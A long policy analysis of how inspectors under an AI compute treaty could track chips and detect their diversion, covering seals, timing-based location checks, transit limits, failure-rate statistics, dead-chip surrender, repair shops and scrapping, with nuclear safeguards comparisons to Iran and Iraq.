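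A data centre is more like a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor than a sealed store. Operators refuel a CANDU reactor almost every day while it is running, so inspectors cannot seal it shut. Instead, the IAEA uses radiation detectors to count the used fuel bundles on their way to the storage pool.

### Fitting them to a data centre

In the running example, each of the 100 sites has 10,000 chips, and about 3 per cent of them, or 300, fail in an honest year. Staff replace nearly one chip a day, as well as fans, power supplies and cables. If inspectors sealed every server, replacing failed chips alone would break the seals on about a fifth of them each year, and inspectors would soon stop treating a broken seal as a warning.

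Seals make more sense on openings that staff rarely use, such as emergency exits, floor hatches and spare loading doors. Spare and dead chips could share a locked cage with an electronic seal and a camera above it, and staff would put a dead chip in before taking a spare out. Repairs would then move chips within the building without changing the total, which could change only when chips passed through the equipment door.

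That door needs the most attention. A slow diversion of 10,000 chips a year would take only about 100 from each site, or one every three or four days. A camera would easily catch two people wheeling out a full server, which weighs 130 kilograms, but a single chip on its circuit board fits in a rucksack. Doorway detectors can pick up the radiation from plutonium, but a switched-off chip emits nothing for them to detect, so inspectors would have to X-ray bags and parcels as airports do.

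Someone other than the state's own guards has to run the scanner. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of 100 sites would need about 500 inspectors. Unattended scanners that store signed images would be cheaper, but inspectors would learn of a theft only when they reviewed the images. Operators may also object to cameras that could see screens or equipment layouts, which is a reason to point the cameras at doors rather than server aisles.

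Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately because neither needs new technology, though both require physical access to data centres. As an alternative, they discuss having chips report their own location, which reveals less about the site but depends on better security inside the chip.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that a cheater can fake them. Most proposals instead run the cryptographic identity test over a network and measure how long the reply takes.

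1. The inspectorate sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign and starts a clock.
3. When the signed reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for 100 kilometres of distance. A well-resourced state might use a radio link, in which signals travel at nearly the speed of light, so cautious inspectors would use the last column.

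| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 20 km | 30 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer, unless something else is answering for it. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be abroad or may have a bad connection. The time the chip takes to compute its signature adds to the delay and so also makes it seem farther away.

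With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The unsigned outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that each landmark time about 20 replies and keep the fastest, since congestion only adds delay. Inspectors would need to wait until suspicious readings had persisted for hours or days before raising an alarm, because if one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, daily checks on a million chips would produce 1,000 false failures a day.

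The method has worked in small trials. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on H100s. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the measured delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world, but not the other two. One of the 169 landmark machines had the wrong registered location, so it reported an impossibly fast reply, and the method had to discard it.

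### What the reply proves

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a law on chip tracking, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 32-kilometre radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg.

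That is usually enough to enforce an export control, which depends on whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still in Malaysia. But a treaty inspectorate needs to know whether the chip is still in its declared hall, and a chip that the state had moved to a warehouse 20 kilometres away would still pass the check.

The inspectorate could put a landmark inside the hall. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that precision can be very high when the landmark is close to the device. A detour to a warehouse 20 kilometres away would add 200 microseconds to the reply. But a chip may take longer than that to compute a signature, so it would have to answer a burst of quick challenges first and sign the record of them afterwards. This would need new firmware and perhaps new hardware. The landmark would also put the inspectorate's equipment back on the site, where it would need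 its own seals and cameras.

The location check, like the identity test, depends on the chip's private key staying secret. An ordinary computer at the declared site with a copy of the key would answer every challenge on time. Inspectors would not see the same key answering from two places, because the real chip would stay off the network. The server's main processor creates a similar weakness, because most AI chips cannot connect to a network directly and rely on that processor to relay their messages. The protocol has to ensure that the main processor can relay signatures but not produce them. Packaging the two processors together makes them harder to separate.

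A diverted chip whose key has not been copied can only stay silent, which helps inspectors narrow their search. Suppose that 40,000 of the million chips have not replied for a month. Most are dead, in storage, or on networks without an outside connection, but 10,000 have been diverted. One in four silent chips is therefore missing, so inspectors would need only 11 random checks among them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing one, compared with 300 across the whole stock. Honest operators who isolate their networks for security would make the silent group larger, so more checks would be needed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists compatibility with such networks among the unsolved problems.

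### Why older chips are harder to track

A manufacturer has to put the private key into a chip at the factory, and nobody can securely add one to a chip already sold. Nvidia's tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, runs a program on the customer's machines that collects data on each chip. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips only, it also requests signed evidence of the chip's identity and software, which Nvidia checks against the expected values. The H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, has a key, but the service does not use it for these checks, so it can monitor the million chips in the running example but cannot verify them in this way.

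The prototype on H100s suggests the obstacle is software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research estimating that a firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and an estimate that the whole system could take as little as six months. The system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year, which is far less than the $300 million the missing 10,000 chips are worth. For chips with no usable key, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside the chip. Otherwise, inspectors must rely on seals and cameras.

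### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced AI chips can be tracked abroad. As of early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

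The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require some mechanism for tracking the location of exported chips or monitoring the inventory, though not necessarily location signals. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, and the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for an audit. The objection is sound, as the replicas in the Supermicro case suggest. The bill also explicitly does not require kill switches. Even in its strictest form, the law would cover only chips sent abroad, so it would do little to help a foreign inspectorate track chips inside the United States.

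Nvidia's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

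On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The service already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no start date or list of chip models, and that nobody outside the company has checked the 100,000 figure. The service may deter smugglers, but it runs on machines that the operator controls and sends its results to an American company, so neither China nor the United States could rely on it alone to monitor the other under a treaty.

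### Chips on the road

Smugglers have taken advantage of the time chips spend in transit, outside any data hall. According to Transformer, investigations of chip smuggling usually find that the chips were diverted on the way, often by a shell company in a third country that received them, relabelled them and shipped them on. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some servers with Blackwell chips reached China via Southeast Asia. A signed delivery note is therefore weak evidence if the receiver is part of the scheme.

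Nuclear inspectors compare the sender's report of each shipment with the receiver's and follow up any difference. For chips, both sides should send the inspectorate a list of identifiers, and the lists should match exactly. The container is sealed at departure, either by an inspector or with an electronic seal that the inspectorate controls. An inspector at the destination checks the seal and tests a few of the chips. The seal could include a tracker, because the chips are switched off in transit and cannot respond to a landmark server.

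The treaty also needs a limit on how long chips can be in transit. The number in transit is the number sent each day multiplied by the days each load spends on the road. If the state moves 100,000 chips a year between its sites, or about 274 a day, and each journey takes five days, around 1,400 chips are on the road at any time. If the treaty allows thirty days, that could rise to about 8,200. The state could then run each load at a covert facility for 25 of the thirty days before replacing it with a newer one, keeping nearly 7,000 chips running there while its records still accounted for every chip. A short limit, and seals that record when they were opened, would prevent this.

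### When a load disappears

Suppose the state reports that thieves have taken a lorry with 40 servers. That is 320 chips, worth about $10 million at the price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. Cargo thieves would certainly want them, so the story is plausible. An inspector would want to know:

- whether the state had announced the shipment in advance, and whether it reported the loss before or after the load was due;
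- where the tracker last sent a signal, and whether that place lies on the declared route;
- whether the driver, the guards and the loading staff, interviewed separately, give the same account;
- whether the receiving site had empty racks, power and cooling ready for 40 servers;
- whether a foreign insurer investigated the claim and paid it;
- whether anyone has since tried to sell the chips, connect them to a landmark or ask the manufacturer for a repair.

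The insurer and the manufacturer are useful because, unlike the police, they may be outside the state's control. None of these answers would prove a theft, and a real theft may leave few traces. Inspectors could still set an annual ceiling on the transit losses they accept, say 500 chips, and keep any chips above it on the register as missing until they are found. A state would need 32 such lorries to explain away 10,000 chips, and few honest owners would keep sending $10 million loads without guards after the first two or three thefts.

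### Iran since June 2025

Iran's uranium shows what happens when inspectors lose continuity of knowledge. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors visited the country's facilities almost daily. The IAEA could therefore estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June. Its reports still give that figure, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

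In a report dated 13 November 2026, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier and was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At a press conference in Vienna later that month, Grossi said the agency did not know where the material was or what had happened to it, and put the gap at about 18 months.

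The IAEA never had continuity of knowledge at Iran's underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stores its uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026), but the photographs do not show what the vehicles contain.

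Iran now says that inspectors can return only as part of a wider political agreement, while Grossi wants gradual technical steps that do not depend on one, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. A compute treaty would do well to settle before any war how inspectors would return after one, while both sides still have a reason to agree.

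### Recounting after a gap

After a long gap, inspectors have to take a new opening count. They should work from their own copy of the last register, kept outside the country, and ask the state to produce or explain every chip on it. If 10,000 chips are missing after 17 months, nobody can tell when they left. Inspectors should assume they left on the first day of the gap, which would have given the chips time to perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

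Even if a full recount finds every chip in its place, the state could have used the chips elsewhere between counts and brought them back. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two weeks at a covert facility, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Most gaps will be much smaller, such as a two-hour camera failure. Inspectors can then estimate how many chips could have left in that time. If the site has one loading bay and it takes an hour to fill a lorry with 40 eight-chip servers, at most two lorries could have left, carrying 640 of the site's 10,000 chips. A random check of 46 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a loss of that size. It would probably miss the theft of ten chips, and detecting that with the same confidence would take about 2,600 checks. Inspectors should therefore record short gaps as well, and do a full count at any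 site where cameras often fail.

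## Testing claims that chips have failed

An operator can cover for a diverted chip by reporting it as broken, without leaving a dummy in its place or staging the theft of a lorry. In the running example, the state would claim 40,000 failures in a year when only 30,000 chips, or 3 per cent, had failed. Inspectors can test that claim by comparing it with the normal failure rate, if they know it, or by asking to see the 40,000 dead chips.

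### What operators mean by a failure

Published failure rates mix up four events. An error is a fault that the chip or its software records, such as a corrupted number in memory, and the chip may keep working afterwards. A swap is when technicians replace a unit in a server with a spare, often before they know what is wrong. A repair returns the unit to service. A chip is dead when nobody can repair it at a sensible price. Only dead chips should leave the register, but most published figures count errors or the interruptions they cause.

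Recorded errors can outnumber replaced chips by a thousand to one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its records show 14,821 errors on 448 A100s over 895 days, and staff replaced four of the chips. They show 1,821 errors on 608 H100s over 146 days, and staff replaced two. A few bad chips can also produce most of the errors. In an earlier version of the study, a single chip accounted for 99 per cent of the 38,905 errors of one type.

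Many failures that stop a training run can be fixed without new hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, a restart resolved 73 per cent of failures.

### What the published figures measure

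*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the most familiar source on chip failures, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 interruptions had meant a dead chip, the failure rate would have been about 9 per cent a year. But Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest, so the count is poor evidence of how many chips had permanently failed.

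Meta has since published figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU computation used to be the main cause. Engineers cut its share of interruptions to 7.4 per cent by fixing specific faults and quickly isolating faulty chips, and memory faults are now the main cause, at 23 per cent. Another 37 interruptions, all from numerical errors, came from seven machines.

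Less data is available for newer hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster, including two in which a GPU lost contact with its server. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators early in their product life, where the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. These figures don't show how many of the chips died.

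The largest set of lifetimes comes from Titan, a retired American supercomputer with older GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of them. The first failure was an uncorrectable memory error in 3,093 and a loss of contact with the server's main processor in 1,127. Either fault can lead to replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters.

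The last column below converts each figure into a yearly rate per chip, as if every event had killed one.

| Source | Chips observed | What was counted | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s, 895 days | chips replaced | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s, 146 days | chips replaced | 0.8% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 GPUs | interruptions from GPU memory or computation | 3% |
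| *SSH-Net* | 19,319 GPUs, about six years | first serious fault | 3.5% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 16,000 H100s, 54 days | interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 GPUs, 55 days | all failures | 22% |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | IBM's AI clusters | hardware failures | 24–60% |

Only the two rows for Delta count chips that somebody took out of service, and together they count only six. Two replacements among 608 H100s over 146 days are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 3 per cent a year. Even a replaced chip may work again after repair. The 3 per cent in the running example is therefore plausible, but an inspectorate could not defend it against a state that claimed 4 per cent.

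### Why honest operators have different rates

More data would help only to a degree, because no single failure rate applies to all chips. Chips tend to fail more often when they are new and when they are old. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. On Delta, most of the worst memory errors occurred during testing, before normal service. Old chips wear out, and people in China's repair trade told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance.

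Heat is another cause. Titan's GPUs survived less well in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one, and survival also varied with the cabinet's position in the room. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical model of these location effects. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists memory and connection errors among the effects of a hot server room.

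Chips probably also fail more often under heavier load. Delta's H100s were busy only 41 per cent of the time on average, and its staff noticed that one kind of A100 failure tended to occur during demanding AI benchmarks. A training cluster that runs day and night should therefore have a higher failure rate than Delta.

Failures also differ between chip models and production batches. Per chip, Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its A100s, perhaps because an H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and an A100 has 40, but several other H100 components were more reliable. Titan's old and new batches seem to have failed in different ways, which is why *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) leaves out the new batch.

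Failure rates also depend on the operator's skill. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how a company cut the daily hardware failure rate of its cluster from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by dealing with recurring faults. The company also found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs.

### Thirty thousand failures, give or take

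Suppose first that inspectors know the true rate is exactly 3 per cent. Each of the million chips then fails or survives by chance, like a weighted coin, and the standard deviation of the total is

σ = √(1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 170 chips

Under the 3.29σ rule from nuclear accounting, inspectors could reliably detect as few as about 560 false failure claims in a year. If a state made 40,000, the excess would be far larger than chance could produce.

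Real failures come in groups, which the coin model ignores. *AIReSim* (2026) presents a simulator of AI cluster reliability and cites studies in which systematic failures, which recur until someone fixes their cause, were orders of magnitude more frequent than random ones. If chips always failed a whole server of eight at a time, σ would rise to about 480, which is still small. A defect in a whole production batch could throw the estimate off by much more.

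The main difficulty is that inspectors don't know the true failure rate. If their estimate is 3 per cent with an uncertainty (σ) of one percentage point, the expected number of failures is uncertain by 10,000 chips, and the uncertainty of 170 from chance adds almost nothing. The smallest false excess they could reliably catch is then about 33,000 a year, which is more than all the honest failures. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, they would have to accept claims of up to about 46,000. The state that claimed 40,000 would have only a 26 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

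To detect 10,000 false failure claims, inspectors would have to know the failure rate to within 0.3 percentage points, or a tenth of its value. If they split that goal between four diversion routes and allowed only 2,500 false claims, they would need to know the rate to within 0.08 points.

Enough data for the easier of these targets is not hard to get. Monitoring about 3,200 comparable H100s honestly for a year would be enough to estimate a 3 per cent failure rate to within 0.3 points. Making sure the chips are comparable is harder. If the reference chips are a year younger than the chips being checked, or sit in a cooler building, the estimate will be wrong despite its precision.

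### Better estimates of the honest rate

Inspectors can start by comparing the state's own sites. Each of the 100 sites should report about 300 failures. If the state reports all 10,000 diverted chips as failures at ten sites, each of those will report 1,300, which poor cooling could not explain. If it spreads them evenly, every site will report 400 and none will stand out. Inspectors then have to compare the state's failure rate with those of other countries, adjusting for chip age, model and temperature, all of which they can check. Load is harder to check because they would need to know what the chips had been doing.

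Manufacturers' return records are useful evidence when the state doesn't control the manufacturer. Nvidia normally gives a three-year warranty and usually replaces a defective GPU. An owner with 10,000 real failures under warranty would give up more than $300 million by not claiming. So if a state reports 40,000 failures and the manufacturer has received claims for only 30,000, inspectors have reason to ask about the other 10,000. The check is of little use for chips out of warranty.

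Public warranty data are too coarse to test these claims, because they combine all of a company's products and so cannot give a failure rate for one model of data-centre chip. For example, Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Warranty Claims Have Increased By 1000%* relays a report by the newsletter Warranty Week that Nvidia's claims rose ninefold, and suggests that a power connector on its newer graphics cards is the cause. An inspectorate would need the manufacturer's own list of returned units, with an identifier and a diagnosis for each.

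A chip's error logs from before a reported failure can support or undermine the claim that it failed. When part of an H100's memory goes bad, the chip replaces the faulty row with a spare and records the event. If no spare is left, it records that too, and staff at the Delta supercomputer replace chips that do this repeatedly. A chip reported as failed because of bad memory should therefore have earlier memory errors in its log. Other faults come without warning. On Delta, no hardware errors preceded the errors in connections between GPUs, and 99 per cent of the failures of one helper processor in the A100s appeared in isolation. A clean log before a failure is therefore suspicious only if this happens much more often at one site than at others.

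The operator also writes the logs, so it could forge them. Cui and colleagues combined three kinds of record: the system logs, the database that schedules users' jobs, and status readings taken from every GPU once a minute. A forger would have to make all three agree. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring the operator to submit a hash of each day's records that evening, so that nobody could invent a chip's fault history after deciding to divert it. A state that planned months ahead could still plant false errors in the records.

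Detecting a small excess of reported failures takes a test that runs for years. Suppose that the state's failure rate, compared with that of similar chips abroad, normally drifts by 0.1 percentage points from year to year, so that σ is 1,000 chips. If the state began to report 2,000 false failures a year, the running score that nuclear inspectors use would reach its limit after about four years, by which time the state would have diverted 8,000 chips. If it jumped to 10,000 false failures a year, the score would pass the limit at once. But this test compares the state with its own past. If the state has inflated its failures since the treaty began, its past figures are already false, and its yearly totals will look steady.

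### Asking for the dead chip

If inspectors insist on seeing every failed chip before it leaves the register, they can count the failures and no longer need to know whether the true rate is 1 per cent or 6. The rule on broken chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues in effect requires this. If a state claims that 40,000 H100s have failed but can show only 30,000 dead ones, 10,000 are unaccounted for.

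The test also takes little inspection time. Because a quarter of the claimed failures are false, checking 11 at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the state had added only 1,000 false claims to its 30,000 real failures, they would need to check 92 for the same chance. They could also examine every unit, which for 30,000 dead chips would take about three person-years at ten minutes each.

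The surrender rule also benefits honest states. An operator whose cooling system breaks down might lose 6 per cent of its chips in a year, and any test based on the expected failure rate would flag it. Under the surrender rule, the operator would only have to open its store of dead chips for inspection.

A dead chip is harder to identify than a live one, though, because it may be unable to prove its identity or calculate anything. Inspectors could work through these steps:

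1. Read the identifier and check any tag they attached at the opening count.
2. Take off the heat sink, or X-ray the unit, and confirm that the processor and all its memory are there. Damage no longer matters.
3. Plug the unit into a server that the inspectorate owns and run the cryptographic identity test.
4. If it signs, run the timed calculation.

A unit that signs correctly but fails the calculation is the right chip, but faulty. A unit that does not respond at all is harder to identify, because inspectors can rely only on its markings and any photographs of its surface from the opening count.

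It is uncertain how many failed chips would be unable to sign, but Meta's figures suggest that many might still be able to. In the count by Salpekar and colleagues, memory faults were about three times as common as faults in computation, and a chip with bad memory may still be able to sign. If most dead chips in other countries could sign and nearly all of one state's could not, inspectors should send a sample of its chips to a laboratory.

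### Working chips with a failed label

An operator can label a working chip as failed. This helps divert the chip only if it can leave the site because of its label, for example to go to a repair shop. If it stays in a locked cage until inspectors destroy it, the state has only lost a working chip. Failed chips should therefore stay under seal like any others.

Inspectors will also find working chips among those declared dead at honest sites, because technicians pull units out in a hurry and many faults clear after a restart. Inspectors should return these chips to the register as working, without accusing the site of cheating. A site that is cheating might alter a healthy chip's firmware to make it look dead, so inspectors should reload the chip's software and test it in their own server.

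### Dead chips as stand-ins

A more dangerous trick is to surrender a genuine dead H100 that was never on the register. It would pass every physical examination, and the state could give it the label from a chip running at the covert facility. Each unregistered dead chip would therefore let the state divert one working chip.

A state could secretly keep 30,000 dead H100s that it claimed to have scrapped before the treaty, then divert 30,000 working ones and present the dead chips in their place. The accounts would still balance. Owners should therefore declare both working and dead chips at the start, and inspectors should tag or destroy the dead ones immediately. A state could also buy broken chips abroad, so a treaty should require sellers to report them. The signing test catches substitutes that still respond, and tags attached at the opening count help identify those that don't.

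A state can also build a working unit from dead ones, for example by moving a good processor from a damaged circuit board to a sound board whose own processor has died. If it had to surrender both units complete, it would then be one unit short. It gains only if inspectors accept part of a unit, such as a bare board with the explanation that the processor burned out and somebody threw it away. The treaty should require the state to surrender the processor with its memory attached, because that part does the computing. Boards, fans and casings should not count as surrendered units.

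A technician repairing a chip may fit a new board with a new serial number, so the register should identify each chip by its processor and record the board's serial number only for convenience.

### The repair trade in restricted chips

China has an industry that repairs AI chips banned from sale there under American rules. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites two Shenzhen repair firms' estimate that around a dozen firms do this work. They mostly repair H100s, which the United States barred from sale to China in September 2022, as well as A100s. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but Nvidia cannot lawfully service or replace them there.

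One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. The other repairs up to 200 a month. Their work includes diagnosing and repairing memory faults and replacing broken parts. At full capacity, the two firms would return 8,400 chips to service in a year, close to the 10,000 in the detection goal.

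The first firm charges the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the second charges about a tenth of the original price. Either way, a repair costs far less than a new H100, so an owner has good reason to try one before discarding a chip. Inspectors should doubt a state's claim that nearly all its failed chips were beyond repair if its own workshops are repairing many chips of the same model.

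Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Demand for unapproved repairs suggests otherwise, although the reported volumes come from the repair firms, which spoke anonymously and had an interest in attracting customers.

A failed H100 in Germany would normally go back to Nvidia, leaving a foreign record that inspectors could check, whereas one in China goes to a local workshop under the government's jurisdiction. A treaty would have to make repair shops declared sites with their own balance, in which chips received should equal the sum of chips returned, dead chips surrendered and chips still under repair.

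Repairs need a time limit. If 15,000 chips a year go for repair for 60 days each, about 2,500 are in repair at any moment. If the state says repairs take six months, that number rises to about 7,400, and some of those chips could be running somewhere else. Slow repairs are often genuine. On the cluster described in *SIGMA*, the outside company that serviced the accelerators largely determined how long repairs took. Inspectors can allow for genuine delays by visiting the repair shop and checking chips picked at random from its list.

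Repair shops might also lead inspectors to the covert facility. At a failure rate of 3 per cent a year, 10,000 diverted chips would produce about 300 failures annually, which the state would have to write off or have repaired. If a shop logged the identity of every chip it powered on, its log could reveal a chip that the register listed as destroyed. Repairers would be reluctant to share this information, as the sources in the Reuters report were wary of attracting scrutiny from either government. A state could also avoid outside shops by setting up its own secret workshop.

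### Chips returned abroad

When a failed chip is returned under warranty, it leaves the country and a replacement usually arrives. This appears in the accounts as one departure and one arrival, with different identifiers. A state could exploit this by diverting a working chip, reporting it as failed, and sending the manufacturer an empty casing. The inspectorate would find out if someone at the manufacturer opened the box, checked the identifier, and reported the discrepancy.

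The return centre should therefore confirm each chip's identity, and the chip should stay on the state's register until the centre has done so. If 15,000 failed chips a year went abroad this way and each confirmation took 30 days, about 1,200 would be waiting at any time. Inspectors could seal the boxes at departure, as they would for any other shipment.

Manufacturers may refurbish a returned chip and sell it to another customer, so its entry should move to the next owner. If the manufacturer marked the chip as dead in one country and then sold it in another, someone could later use its identifier to cover for a different chip.

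None of this works when the manufacturer is subject to the government being inspected, as Nvidia would be if the United States were under inspection. Inspectors would then need to examine the failed chips themselves before the chips left the data centre.

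## Testing claims that chips were scrapped or destroyed

Chips also come off the register before they fail. Operators scrap old ones to make room for faster models, and a fire or a bomb can destroy a whole data hall at once. A state could use either event to explain the absence of chips it has moved to a covert facility.

### How many chips retire

Suppose operators retire every chip after five years. A state that keeps its fleet at a million chips would then scrap a fifth of them, about 200,000, each year, compared with 30,000 failures. (The figure would be nearer 185,000 if 3 per cent of chips failed each year before retirement.) To hide a diversion of 10,000 chips, the state would have to fake only 5 per cent of the scrapping.

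A growing fleet retires a far smaller share of its chips each year than a fleet of constant size, because most of its chips are young. If chips last five years and purchases double every year, then for every chip that retires, the operators have bought 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the five years since they bought it. Those 62 are still in service, so yearly retirements are one sixty-second of the fleet, or about 1.6 per cent. The table gives the share for other lifetimes and growth rates.

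| Yearly purchases | Three-year life | Five-year life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| growing by half each year | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| doubling each year | 7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

If 1.6 per cent of chips are retired each year, a state with a million chips would retire only 16,000 a year. To hide 10,000 of them, it would have to falsify more than 60 per cent of that year's claims that chips were scrapped or destroyed.

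A treaty that halts growth therefore causes a surge in this outflow. Suppose that purchases doubled every year until the treaty froze the fleet at a million chips. About 32,000 chips would reach five years old in the first year, 65,000 in the second, 129,000 in the third, 258,000 in the fourth and 516,000 in the fifth. In that fifth year, the state could hide 10,000 chips by falsifying 2 per cent of its scrapping claims. The real peak would probably be lower and later, because owners barred from expanding have less need to free up space and power for newer chips.

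Five years is a guess at how long an AI chip stays in service, because the H100 only reached customers in 2022 and nobody has yet seen a large fleet of them grow old. Company accounts give a rough idea, though they record the period over which a company spreads a server's cost, and a server may run long after its owner has written it off. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its own figure to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that such figures were too long for chips with a product cycle of two or three years. But repair shops in China were still fixing A100s in 2025, five years after Nvidia launched them, and the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer ran for about six years.

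An unusual number of scrapped chips is a less reliable warning of diversion than an unusual number of failures, because owners decide when to retire their chips. An owner may honestly scrap 100,000 one year and 300,000 the next because a new model has arrived or electricity has become more expensive. Inspectors could hardly predict legitimate scrapping closely enough for a statistical test, so they would do better to watch the chips being scrapped.

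### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows what can happen when inspectors don't witness destruction. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed part of its stock. It later admitted this and asked the inspectors to accept its figures for what it had destroyed.

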